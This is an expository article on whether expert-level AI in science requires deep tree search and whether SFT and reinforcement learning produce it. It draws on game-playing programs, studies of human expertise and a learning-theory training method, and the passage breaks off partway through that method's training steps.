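# Deep search in scientific reasoning: whether expert-level AI needs it and whether current training produces it

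## Chains, trees and the two claims in dispute

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from everything before it. When it writes out intermediate reasoning before answering, researchers call that text a chain of thought. This practice has made language models considerably better at mathematics and science, and it has started an argument about how capable they can become. Some researchers hold that hard scientific problems can be solved only by search, in which a solver tries several approaches, abandons most of them and returns to earlier choices. They also say that the usual training methods teach models little of this. Others think that good judgement about what to try first removes much of the need for search, or that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) already teaches models to search.

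In the 1950s, Newell, Shaw and Simon described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. Much of the vocabulary in the current dispute comes from *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025), a learning theory paper that opens with a small problem about whole numbers.

### A proof and the attempts behind it

The task is to prove that no pairwise coprime positive integers a, b and c (no two of them share a factor above 1) satisfy

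a² + b² = 6c².

A prover might start by trying to show that one side of a² + b² = 6c² is always larger than the other. Let b be the larger of a and b. (They can only be equal if both are 1, and 2 is not six times a square.) When c is larger than b, the approach works, since a² + b² < 2c² < 6c². When c is smaller than a, it doesn't, because a² + b² is then more than 2c² and may be either less or more than 6c². With c = 7 and a = 11, for example, 6c² is 294, while a² + b² is 290 if b = 13 and 346 if b = 15. Comparing sizes therefore cannot rule out that the two sides are equal for some other choice of numbers. The problem is with the whole approach, so the prover goes back to the beginning.

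The next idea is to compare remainders, since the two sides cannot be equal if they leave different remainders on division by some number k. Natural choices for k are 2 and 3, the prime factors of the coefficient 6. For k = 2, the right side is even, so the left side must be even too, which means a and b are both even or both odd. They cannot both be even because they are coprime, but they can both be odd, so the prover has no contradiction.

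This time the prover goes back only as far as the choice of k, and chooses 3. When divided by 3, a square leaves remainder 0 if its root is a multiple of 3 and remainder 1 otherwise, because (3n + 1)² = 3(3n² + 2n) + 1 and (3n + 2)² = 3(3n² + 4n + 1) + 1. At most one of a and b is a multiple of 3, so a² + b² leaves remainder 1 or 2. The right side, 6c², leaves remainder 0, so the two sides can't be equal and the proof is complete.

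A second proof was within reach, and it begins from the discovery that seemed useless. If a and b are both odd, each of their squares leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, so the left side leaves 2. The right side leaves 6 when c is odd and 0 when c is even. Written out with its failures, the whole effort looks like this:

- Prove that a² + b² = 6c² has no solution
  - Compare the sizes of the two sides: stuck when c is smallest
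  - Compare remainders modulo k
    - k = 2: a and b are both odd, no contradiction
      - k = 8: the left side leaves 2, the right side 0 or 6, proved
    - k = 3: the left side leaves 1 or 2, the right side 0, proved

Each meaningful assertion or move in such a record is a reasoning step, which usually takes many tokens to write. A chain is a sequence of steps that starts from the problem. The search tree is the branching record of all the steps tried, including dead ends. Depth is the number of successive steps from the problem to a point in the tree, and breadth is the number of alternatives considered at one point. Backtracking means abandoning a branch and resuming from an earlier step. A golden path is a path through the tree that ends in a correct solution. One tree can hold several golden paths, as the remainders modulo 8 show. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua draw their tree, which omits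 modulo 8, with thirteen numbered nodes. The golden path passes through six of them, so it is five steps deep.

A validator is a procedure that checks whether a finished solution and its reasoning are correct. Examples include a teacher marking homework and a program that checks formal proofs. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, and most methods for teaching a model to search depend on that difference.

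A solver sometimes gives up a branch that could have succeeded. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call an unfinished chain correct if some continuation, within a length limit, turns it into a complete solution that the validator accepts. By that standard the step modulo 2 was correct, because modulo 8 completes it. Without the length limit, the useless size comparison would also count as correct, because a prover could write the argument modulo 3 after it and the whole would be a valid, if clumsy, proof.

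The case for backtracking rests partly on how errors compound over many steps. The step-success probability, γ, is the chance that a model's next proposed step can still be extended to a correct solution. If γ is 0.9 at every step, the steps are independent and the model never backtracks, a five-step solution is correct about 59% of the time and a fifty-step solution about 0.5% of the time. Backtracking helps only if the solver returns to a suitable step. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) points out that going back one step may leave the solver in a branch that went wrong earlier, while going back too far discards useful work.

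A textbook would print only one of the two golden paths. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, make this omission the centre of their account. They write the real production of a hard solution as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a),

where q is the question, the s's are the printed steps, a is the answer, and the z's are the thoughts that came before any of it and that nobody printed. For school algebra the printed steps are roughly how a person finds the solution. For harder problems they are not.

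### What depth does not measure

A long text does not imply a deep search, because a model can spend a page on one step or restate the same step many times. In the puzzle Countdown, the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and each step replaces two numbers with one. With four numbers, no branch can go deeper than three steps, as *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) notes, however many branches the solver writes out. In their survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly say that a long chain of text amounts to complex problem solving only when something constrains, evaluates and revises it.

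People who argue about deep search mean a search with many successive steps and real choices along the way, where the evidence that a choice was wrong arrives only several steps later. Long multiplication of two large numbers is deep only in the literal sense. It takes many successive steps, but its breadth is one because the procedure fixes each step. Depth is also different from the time a task takes. If an experiment needs a week in an incubator, that week adds nothing to the tree.

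The number of layers in a neural network is another kind of depth. The network produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers once. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) argues that a single pass cannot in general carry out a procedure whose number of steps grows with the problem. Writing the steps down gets around this limit, because each new token starts another pass that can use the earlier steps. A network with few layers can therefore write out a deeper search than one with many.

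Last, a finished proof has a dependency structure, the pattern of which statements depend on which. In the proof modulo 3, the remainders of the left and right sides do not depend on each other, so the prover could establish them in either order. The longest line of dependence is therefore shorter than the path the prover took. Neither length includes the failed attempts that came before. Xiang and colleagues give an example from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line rotates about one point of a finite set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. Contestants had to show that some starting line uses every point as a pivot infinitely often. The solution needs no advanced knowledge and fits in a few sentences. It begins by choosing a line that splits the points into two roughly equal groups, but a reader cannot see why until the end. According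 to Xiang and colleagues, most contestants tried standard constructions that failed, and only a handful solved the problem.

### How training changes a model

A model starts as a base model, trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model given a question continues the text and may or may not answer. Two of those later stages matter most here.

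Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example solutions token by token. For a problem x whose example solution consists of tokens t₁ to t_N, the training adjusts the network to raise

log π(t₁ | x) + log π(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log π(t_N | x, t₁, …, t_N₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to a token after the text before it. At each position the model sees the example's own earlier tokens, even where it would itself have written something else. A model trained on the textbook version of the proof learns to write "reduce modulo 3" soon after the equation. It never sees the size comparison, or the retreat from it. That gap comes from the examples and not from the method: Beresnev and colleagues, among others, apply SFT to examples that include failed branches and the return from them.

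In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes a batch of solutions to a problem, and a program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common version then subtracts the batch average from each score. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

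RLVR can reward backtracking that no human example contained, but it does not require backtracking. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as reinforcing any reasoning that yields a correct answer, including a lucky guess or two errors that cancel. A check on final answers is also weaker than a validator in the sense above, which examines the reasoning too. The coprime problem has no final answer to compare with a key, so training on it with RLVR would require a program that checks proofs.

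### Search run around a model

SFT and RLVR change the model itself. Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and organise search at inference, when the model is used. The simplest way is to sample k independent solutions and check whether any is correct. Pass@k is the share of problems solved this way. In tree terms, all the branching happens at the root, and no attempt uses information from another.

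*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) branches at every step. A program prompts the model for candidate next steps, prompts it again to rate how promising each resulting position is, and then selects which positions to extend. The clearest test was the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be solved with 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. The model rated each position as sure, maybe or impossible, and the program kept the best five at each level, which is breadth-first search.

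On a hundred of the harder games, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of thought and 74% with the tree. With a hundred independent chains per game, it solved 49%, counting a game as solved if any chain was right. About 60% of the single chains had already failed at the first step. GPT-4 is an old model and these scores are out of date, but the source of the improvement still bears on the dispute. The success rate was 45% when the program kept only the best position at each level, so more than half of the improvement over a single chain came from rating candidates before choosing among them. The rest came from keeping several branches open.

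Yao and colleagues also built a depth-first version, which follows the most promising branch until the model rates it hopeless, then goes back one step. On the coprime problem, it would try other ways to compare sizes before giving up on the comparison.

Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go and chess, spends its effort less evenly. It repeats a cycle of four operations:

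1. Selection: the program starts at the root and follows the highest-scoring step at each point until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: the model proposes new steps there.
3. Evaluation: the program estimates how promising they are, either by having the model continue to a full solution and checking it, or with a network trained to predict the outcome.
4. Backpropagation: the program passes the result back up the path and updates the record of every step on it.

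A common form of the score is Q + cP√N / (1 + n), where Q is the average result of earlier cycles through that step, P is the probability the model gave to the step, N and n count visits to the parent and to the step itself, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as n grows, which sends the program back to less-visited branches. Every cycle starts again from the root, so the program needs no separate backtracking step.

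Using such a search to improve the underlying model has proved harder than using it to get better answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an openly released reasoning model, lists Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. The search could improve performance at inference when paired with a trained evaluator, but repeatedly improving the model through its own searches remained a significant challenge. The report adds that such failures do not prove that the approach cannot work.

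### Where the search happens

Tree of Thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search are forms of external search, in which a separate program stores the tree and calls the model to propose or judge steps. In-context search happens in the model's chain of thought, where the model writes out a branch, writes that the branch has failed, and tries another. In internal search, the network computes look-ahead in its layers without writing anything.

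In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built external search and in-context search (which they call "internal search") on one model trained on board games. For external search, a program ran Monte Carlo tree search using the model and reached grandmaster level in chess while considering roughly a hundred to a thousand moves per decision. For in-context search, they trained the model to write out a small tree of moves and replies before choosing a move. The prompt set the tree's depth, from one to three, and its breadth, from two to five. They left out the largest combination because the text would not fit. A full tree of that size has 155 positions below the root, and the text gets longer quickly as breadth increases.

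Internal search is the hardest to observe. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, with its external search switched off. In selected puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, they could use its internal activity to predict, with 92% accuracy, the move it would choose two turns later. Disturbing that information worsened its choice of current move. The result shows that the network looks ahead along the best line of play, but not that it compares several branches. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes this finding and a similar one in the puzzle game Sokoban as specific to their tasks and limited in range.

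### Two claims

The dispute runs together two claims that need separate evidence.

- The necessity claim: science at expert level or beyond requires deep search.
- The training claim: standard training, meaning SFT and RLVR, does not produce deep search.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept both claims and propose a different training method, the Diligent Learner, to supply what they think is missing. Xiang and colleagues accept that hard problems require deep search but are more hopeful about training. They read the behaviour of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as consistent with in-context search, and propose strengthening that search by combining SFT on written-out searches with reinforcement learning.

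Opponents of the training claim usually start from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning without prior SFT. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, credits that training alone with the emergence of self-checking, reflection and exploration of different strategies. The evidence is suggestive, but a model that writes "wait, let me reconsider" hasn't shown that it goes back to the right step, or how deep in a chain it can do so. A narrower position rejects the training claim for RLVR but keeps it for SFT. An example is *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026), whose subtitle credits RLVR with learning to backtrack efficiently.

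Doubts about the necessity claim draw on evidence from games. Ruoss and colleagues, who trained a network in 2024 to evaluate chess moves directly, argue that in chess, learned judgement can replace explicit search. Jenner and colleagues describe such networks as arguably approaching grandmaster level. Applying this argument to science is an extrapolation, and Jenner and colleagues' own finding complicates it, because part of what looks like judgement in a chess network may be hidden look-ahead.

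A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks that experts search deeply, and that reinforcement learning already teaches models to do so, accepts that deep search is necessary but rejects the claim about training. Someone else may accept the claim about training, because current models search only shallowly, but think that deep search is unnecessary because better judgement will make up for it.

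Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search for a connection between ideas, in which the next step and the stopping point both depend on what has turned up so far. Under that definition, science requires search almost automatically. But the definition also covers looking up a name in an alphabetical list by repeated halving, which never abandons a branch. The necessity claim is worth disputing only in its stronger form, where search means choosing among alternatives, discovering late that one has failed, and going back to try another.

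The two claims together do not imply that AI systems will fall short of expert science, because the training claim concerns only what a model learns to do by itself. A separate program can run a deep search using a model that never learned to search.

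## What human experts and game programs show about deep search

Games are a convenient place to test whether expert-level performance requires deep search. Researchers can count the positions a program examines and estimate from a person's moves how far ahead they were looking. Search is much harder to measure in a working scientist, so most measurements of deep search come from board games and apply to science only by analogy.

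Newell, Shaw and Simon described problem solving as search guided by heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which parts of the search tree to explore. They did not think that people search exhaustively. In their example, a safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who must guess the whole combination needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ tries on average. If each dial clicks faintly at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. Much of the disagreement about science is over whether experts have similar cues to narrow their search.

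### Experts who seem to search little

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters chose better moves than strong club players, but they didn't look much further ahead or consider many more alternatives. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon compared the memories of a master, a good club player and a beginner. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, the master put about sixteen pieces back correctly and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have learned a very large number of familiar groups of pieces, and that recognising a group brings plausible moves to mind.

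Jill Larkin and colleagues described a related difference in physics in 1980. Suppose a stone of known mass falls from a known height, and the task is to find its momentum on landing. A novice starts from the momentum, writes p = mv, sees that v is missing, writes v = gt, sees that t is missing, and only then reaches an equation that contains the height. An expert works forward from the height, finding t, v and p in turn, and hardly seems to search.

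These studies are weaker evidence against deep search than they first appear. The physics problems were textbook exercises, and someone who has solved hundreds of them already knows the method. The memory experiments show that masters take in more of a position, but masters may also search more. De Groot's comparison is the most direct, but it relied on what players said, and players may leave out steps they take quickly. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) notes that later chess research has supported both explanations, and that models which accurately predict an individual chess player's moves have proved difficult to build.

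### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, so nobody can play it from memory, but its features are simple enough to model.

Their model of a player scores a position using a weighted count of features such as partly completed lines. It builds a tree of possible moves by repeatedly extending the sequence that scores best for both sides and dropping moves that score badly. It omits some features at random to imitate lapses of attention. The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the best sequence in the tree. That sequence includes the opponent's replies, so a depth of five covers three of the player's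 own moves.

The model predicted about 41% of moves exactly, and its predictions were worse without the tree search. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares the model visited in its search had a correlation of 0.54 with the squares players looked at. Without that experiment, the depth estimate would rest on the players' moves alone.

To study expertise, the team had thirty people play over five sessions. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session, and playing strength rose by 90 Elo points. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means scoring about three points in every four games.) The researchers attributed 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The weights players gave to features became slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about 7 points, and the rest of the change is unexplained. Among a thousand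 users of a mobile version, depth grew by roughly one step over a hundred games. These users started with poorer weights than the laboratory players, and their weights improved.

When the researchers varied the time limit between 5 and 20 seconds per move, people with more time planned deeper but played no better. In the fitted model, players also overlooked more features at the longest limit, which may have cancelled the benefit of planning deeper.

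The best-fitting planning depths were four to six, higher than players themselves reported and higher than some earlier estimates. Van Opheusden and colleagues say the figure should be treated as approximate because the later moves in a planned line are vague and the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A version of the model that stops sooner gives lower depths, but depth still increases with expertise.

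They also ran a memory test, in the tradition of Chase and Simon, and found that experts were better at reconstructing exactly the features that the model uses to judge positions. They suggest that sharper perception lets experts evaluate more positions per second and so plan deeper. On this account, pattern recognition supports search rather than competing with it. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, treats it as a contribution to an open debate. Researchers have since used four-in-a-row to study language models.

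### The first time anyone plays

People behave differently when a problem is new to them. In *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented 121 variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules. They compared people with an "Intuitive Gamer" model that looks one step ahead, scores each move by how far it advances the player's own line or blocks the opponent's, and chooses with some randomness. They also tested alternatives including a model that searches about five moves deep, Monte Carlo tree search, and random play.

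In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of a game and estimated its likely outcome before playing. The one-step model, running about six imagined games, accounted for 81% of the variation in their estimates across games, which is about as much as any model could, given how much people disagreed. The depth-five model accounted for 66% and Monte Carlo tree search for 60%. In another experiment, 302 people made 9,892 moves in games they had never seen. The one-step model predicted the moves best in 37 of 41 games, although deeper versions did about as well towards the end of a game, when fewer squares were left.

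The one-step model examines about 500 times fewer positions than the depth-five model, so this way of thinking takes little computation, but it is imperfect. For the 78 games where Collins and colleagues could work out the result of best play, that result accounted for only 62% of the variation in people's estimates.

Together, the two studies suggest that people search shallowly at first and more deeply as they learn a game, though the studies used different games and different models. It isn't obvious whether a research scientist is more like a beginner or an experienced player. A chemist has years of practice in chemistry but may be working on a problem that is new to everyone.

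### How programs turn search into judgement

Researchers can test a game program with its search switched off, an experiment psychologists cannot run on people. The results are easier to interpret if we know where the program's judgement comes from.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call their method expert iteration. The "expert" is a tree search, which is slow and strong. The "apprentice" is a neural network, which picks a move at once. Training repeats a loop:

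1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those records.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to guide its next searches, and the loop starts again.

The test game was Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The first expert was a Monte Carlo tree search that played 10,000 simulated games per move. After several rounds of imitation, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against this original search without searching itself. Adding the apprentice to the search produced a player that beat the original in 97% of games. Doubling the original's simulations produced one that beat it in only 56%.

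The apprentice's strength also depended on what it imitated. One version learned only the move the search chose, and another learned how much the search had explored each move. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, so the record of alternatives contained useful information that the final choice left out.

Starting from the same network, expert iteration also learned faster and more steadily, and played better, than a standard form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the network from its own games without search. Later apprentices beat experts from earlier in training, so the network could do in one pass what had previously required a search.

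DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used an independently developed version of the same idea, and AlphaZero extended it to chess and shogi. The network in these programs outputs a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win. Anthony and colleagues explain that a good policy reduces the breadth of the search a program needs, and a good value estimate reduces the depth.

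### What happens when the search is switched off

Learned judgement did not fully replace search in AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone. The network alone was already very good at Go, since its rating was only slightly below the 3,144 of the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, two years earlier. But with a gap of 2,130 points, it would almost never win a game against the full program.

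Playing without search weakens a program less in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that relies on search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from ten million human games. They trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in all. To play, the program picks the legal move that the network scores highest. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which they describe as grandmaster level.

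They also ran a tournament that included two other programs with their search on and off:

| Player | Without search | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess), value network | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues, against Stockfish, its teacher | 2,299 | 2,711 | 412 |

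The Go rating is on a different scale from the others, and the last row compares two different players. In the middle two rows, the search used only 400 simulations per move. A difference of 440 points means Leela with search would score about 93% against the same network without it. On chess puzzles, Leela's value network failed 4.1% of the time alone and 0.4% with search, so search eliminated about 90% of the failures.

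The rating of 2,895 may overstate the network's strength. The same network rated only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess, and people playing fast games have little time to search. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect imitation of Stockfish is still out of reach. Although the network plays without search, it learned from data that Stockfish produced by searching for the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing.

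Networks have since improved. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a recent Leela network that plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone and won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela with search, which are not comparable with Lichess ratings.

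Andy Jones studied the exchange more systematically in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) by training many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on boards of different sizes. He found that training computation can substitute for search computation during play, and vice versa. In his experiments, ten times more training replaced about fifteen times more search, down to a minimum of searching a single position. This surprised him because he had thought search took much less computation than training. His explanation is that search has to find a good move for one position, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

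A reanalysis of Jones's data in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) makes clear that in one set of results, every program trained with searches of 64 positions and only the search during play varied, so the benefit of search did not come from different training. Neumann and Gros later found that strength grows with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). Jones's result means that no fixed amount of search during play is necessary to reach a given standard in Hex. A designer can use more training to reduce the search needed, provided that the training itself can draw on a great deal of search.

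### Look-ahead inside a network

A program may still look ahead internally when its search is switched off. Jenner and colleagues found signs of this using a probe on Leela's network, and found stronger evidence by interfering with the network while it ran.

They made a small change to a puzzle's board that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced its internal activity for one square with the activity from the altered version. If the network's choice got worse, that square must have held information the choice depended on. The square where the player's *next* piece would land, two half-moves later, was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the middle layers typically cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to about 13%. The most important of the ordinary squares had less than a third of that effect on the scale they used.

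They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that single connection lowered the probability of the right move, for example from 50% to 18% or less.

Jenner and colleagues kept only 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing those where look-ahead was likely, so their result is weak evidence of how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves, and that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles where the network finds the correct move but then abandons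 it, and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

So the phrase "chess without search" is accurate only if "search" means explicit search. Researchers don't yet know how much of the network's strength comes from internal look-ahead and how much from recognising patterns. Any look-ahead has to fit into a fixed number of layers, which may be one reason why adding an external search still helps so much.

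### Whether human reasoning is search at all

A common argument on AI forums is that adding tree search to language models copies the wrong thing, because people don't reason the way these engines search, even at chess. On this view, people find constraints that a good move must satisfy, which leave very few moves to search.

In one of their own games, a player ruled out almost every legal move at once by asking at each point what the move had to achieve. Black has lost material and is short of time, but two of Black's pieces bear on the pawn at g2, in front of White's king. If White gets a bishop to g3, the attack is over. Black therefore needs a rook move that opens a line for Black's bishop and gives White no time to defend. Most rook moves fail because White can give check with the queen on h3 and then bring the bishop to g3. Three avoid this, and Black picks the one that sacrifices the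 rook. A few forced moves later, Black needs a check that White cannot safely block on f3. White's queen on h5 guards that square, so Black puts a rook on g4, between the queen and f3, and mates on the next move.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game that gives some support to the idea that understanding can do what search cannot. In a lost position against Stockfish, Leela built a fortress, an arrangement that the stronger side cannot break down. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as easily winning, and its evaluation stayed high for over a hundred moves. The game ended in a draw. Leela was also searching, so the game shows the value of better evaluation within a search, not that a player can do without search.

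The best reply to the argument is that good search also looks at very little of the tree. Chess engines have long used alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already found. With 30 legal moves in each position, a full search to six half-moves would end in 729 million positions. If the program examines the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision after about 54,000. A player with excellent judgement about what to try first would therefore examine so few positions that the search would be hard to recognise as a tree.

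Defenders of the argument correctly point out that engines order their moves by general rules and still examine vastly more positions than people do, while people invent constraints for the position in front of them. But the constraints in the chess example came from looking ahead. Black could rule out most rook moves only by imagining the queen check and the bishop move that would follow, and then backtracking. The winning line also runs to eleven half-moves. The example is evidence that a person can manage with very little breadth, but it doesn't show that a person can manage without depth. It is also a single game, recounted by its winner. The experiments on four-in-a-row are better evidence about people in general, and they found that a model without tree search predicted people's moves less well than a model with it.

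### From games to science

In the late 1980s David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar studied discovery by teaching adults to program a toy vehicle and then asking them to find out what one unexplained key did. The user pressed the key and then a number, N. Many participants first guessed that the key repeated the whole program N times, but it repeated the last N instructions once. Klahr and Dunbar described the participants as searching two linked spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Some, whom they called theorists, found the right idea by searching their memory for a different kind of explanation. Others, the experimenters, ran trials without a clear hypothesis until they noticed a pattern.

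Backtracking is harder when the search covers both hypotheses and experiments. A chess player whose line fails knows that a move was wrong, but a researcher who gets an unexpected result has to decide whether to go back to the hypothesis, which may be wrong, or to the experiment, which may have been a poor test of it. The toy was still much easier to investigate than most scientific problems, because it responded within seconds and its key had one definite function.

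Science also has no list of legal moves. Ruoss and colleagues could train their network by scoring every possible move because a chess position has only about thirty. The search in expert iteration tries every legal move from the current position at least once, so a bad early judgement can't permanently rule out a good move. A search over hypotheses has no such guarantee, because however long it runs, it can't try an idea that nobody proposes. The ability to propose good candidates therefore matters more in science than in Hex or chess.

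Games and science differ most in their feedback. Anthony and colleagues' program took 0.3 seconds to run 10,000 simulations of a Hex game, and the simulations followed the rules exactly. A biologist may wait months for one result, and any simulation that replaces the experiment is only approximate. Slow feedback affects the claim that expert-level AI needs deep search in two opposite ways. It makes good judgement more valuable, because a laboratory can try only a few branches, but also harder to acquire, because the game programs acquired theirs from millions of fast searches. Feedback in mathematics is closer to that in games when a program checks the proofs, although a mathematician has no complete list of possible moves either.

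Finally, the goal of a research project can change along the way. In 1938 the chemist Roy Plunkett, who was working on refrigerants, found that a stored gas had turned into a white solid. The solid was useless as a refrigerant, but it became Teflon. A chess program would have abandoned a similar branch as a failure, because its value estimate measures only the prospect of winning.

The game results support a limited version of the claim that expert-level AI needs deep search. In the chess and Go programs measured with search on and off, search improved play even when the network was already strong, and people who practised a game came to search it more deeply. These results don't establish a minimum search depth for scientific work. Games also show that a system can get by with less search if it learns from a large record of earlier searches that includes the alternatives as well as the final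 choices. Scientific papers mostly report the steps that worked, so a model trained on them gets far less of that record than AlphaZero's network did.

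## The theorem that a tree-building learner can succeed

Published solutions leave out failed attempts, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a training method, the Diligent Learner, in which a model starts from finished solutions and generates the failures itself. They prove that under two conditions the trained model can solve problems by building a search tree that stays small.

An alternative would be to train on records of failed attempts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think collecting these on a large scale is unrealistic, because books rarely contain them. They also doubt that such records would be enough, because a model makes its own mistakes, and seeing how a teacher recovered from different ones may not help it recover.

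### The two conditions

Earlier theories of learning from chains of thought assumed that a single fixed rule predicts the next token of every solution. This is true of long multiplication and of records of other efficient, deterministic procedures. But as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out, anyone who has such a record usually has the procedure too, and doesn't need a model to learn it. In an ordinary proof, writers can phrase the same step in many ways, and several steps may be reasonable. The Diligent Learner therefore works with whole reasoning steps, and needs only a fair chance that each step it proposes is good.

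Let f(x) be the set of all acceptable responses to an input x, and let h(x) be the model's probability distribution over responses. The model is γ-correct on x if

P[y ∈ f(x)] ≥ γ, where y is a response sampled from h(x).

A model that is exactly 0.2-correct needs five attempts on average to produce an acceptable response. When the response is a single reasoning step, it is acceptable if it can still lead to a complete, correct solution, so γ is a lower limit on the step-success probability.

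The first condition is that some efficient learning procedure can produce a model that is γ-correct for the next step, with the same γ above zero at every point in the chain. "Efficient" is used in the sense of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. For any tolerances ε and δ, the procedure must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a model that is γ-correct on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The number of examples it uses may grow only polynomially with the length of the text, 1/ε and log(1/δ). This condition is much weaker than requiring the model to predict the right step every time, since γ could be 0.2 or even 0.01.

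The second condition applies to chains that can no longer lead to a solution. Once such a chain is long enough, a model must be able to efficiently learn to go back to β, the last step at which a solution was still possible. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect this to be easier than choosing the right step in advance. In the proof about a² + b² = 6c², for example, it became clear only after getting stuck that comparing sizes was the wrong approach.

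### How the model builds a tree

The trained model writes its tree in a fixed format with three kinds of marker. The first encloses a reasoning step and gives it a label. The second signals a backtrack and gives the label of the step to return to, which must lie on the current path. The third encloses a finished solution. At each position, the program running the model assigns zero probability to any token that would break this format.

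The tree grows depth-first. The model adds one step after another until it finishes or backtracks, and after backtracking it continues from the step it named. Its context then contains only the path from the problem to that step, without the failed branch. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua advise against including failed branches, because the text would then be unlike the model's training examples. Without them, the model may propose the same bad step again. Their proof allows for this by giving every new attempt the same chance γ.

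### Training from the last step backwards

An untrained model searching for a long solution would almost never find one, so it would have no successes to learn from. The Diligent Learner avoids this by starting from the end of each known solution:

1. Remove the last step from every golden path in the training set, and use SFT to train the model to supply it.
2. Have the model propose B candidates for the last step, and check them. Each correct candidate becomes an example of finishing, and each incorrect one becomes an example of backtracking to the step before.
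3. Fine-tune the model on the larger set. It can now complete solutions that are one step from the end.
4. Remove one more step from every path, and train the model to supply the first missing step. Have it propose B candidates for that step and search onward from each, using what it learned in earlier rounds. Stop each search after a number of branches proportional to the number of steps remaining.
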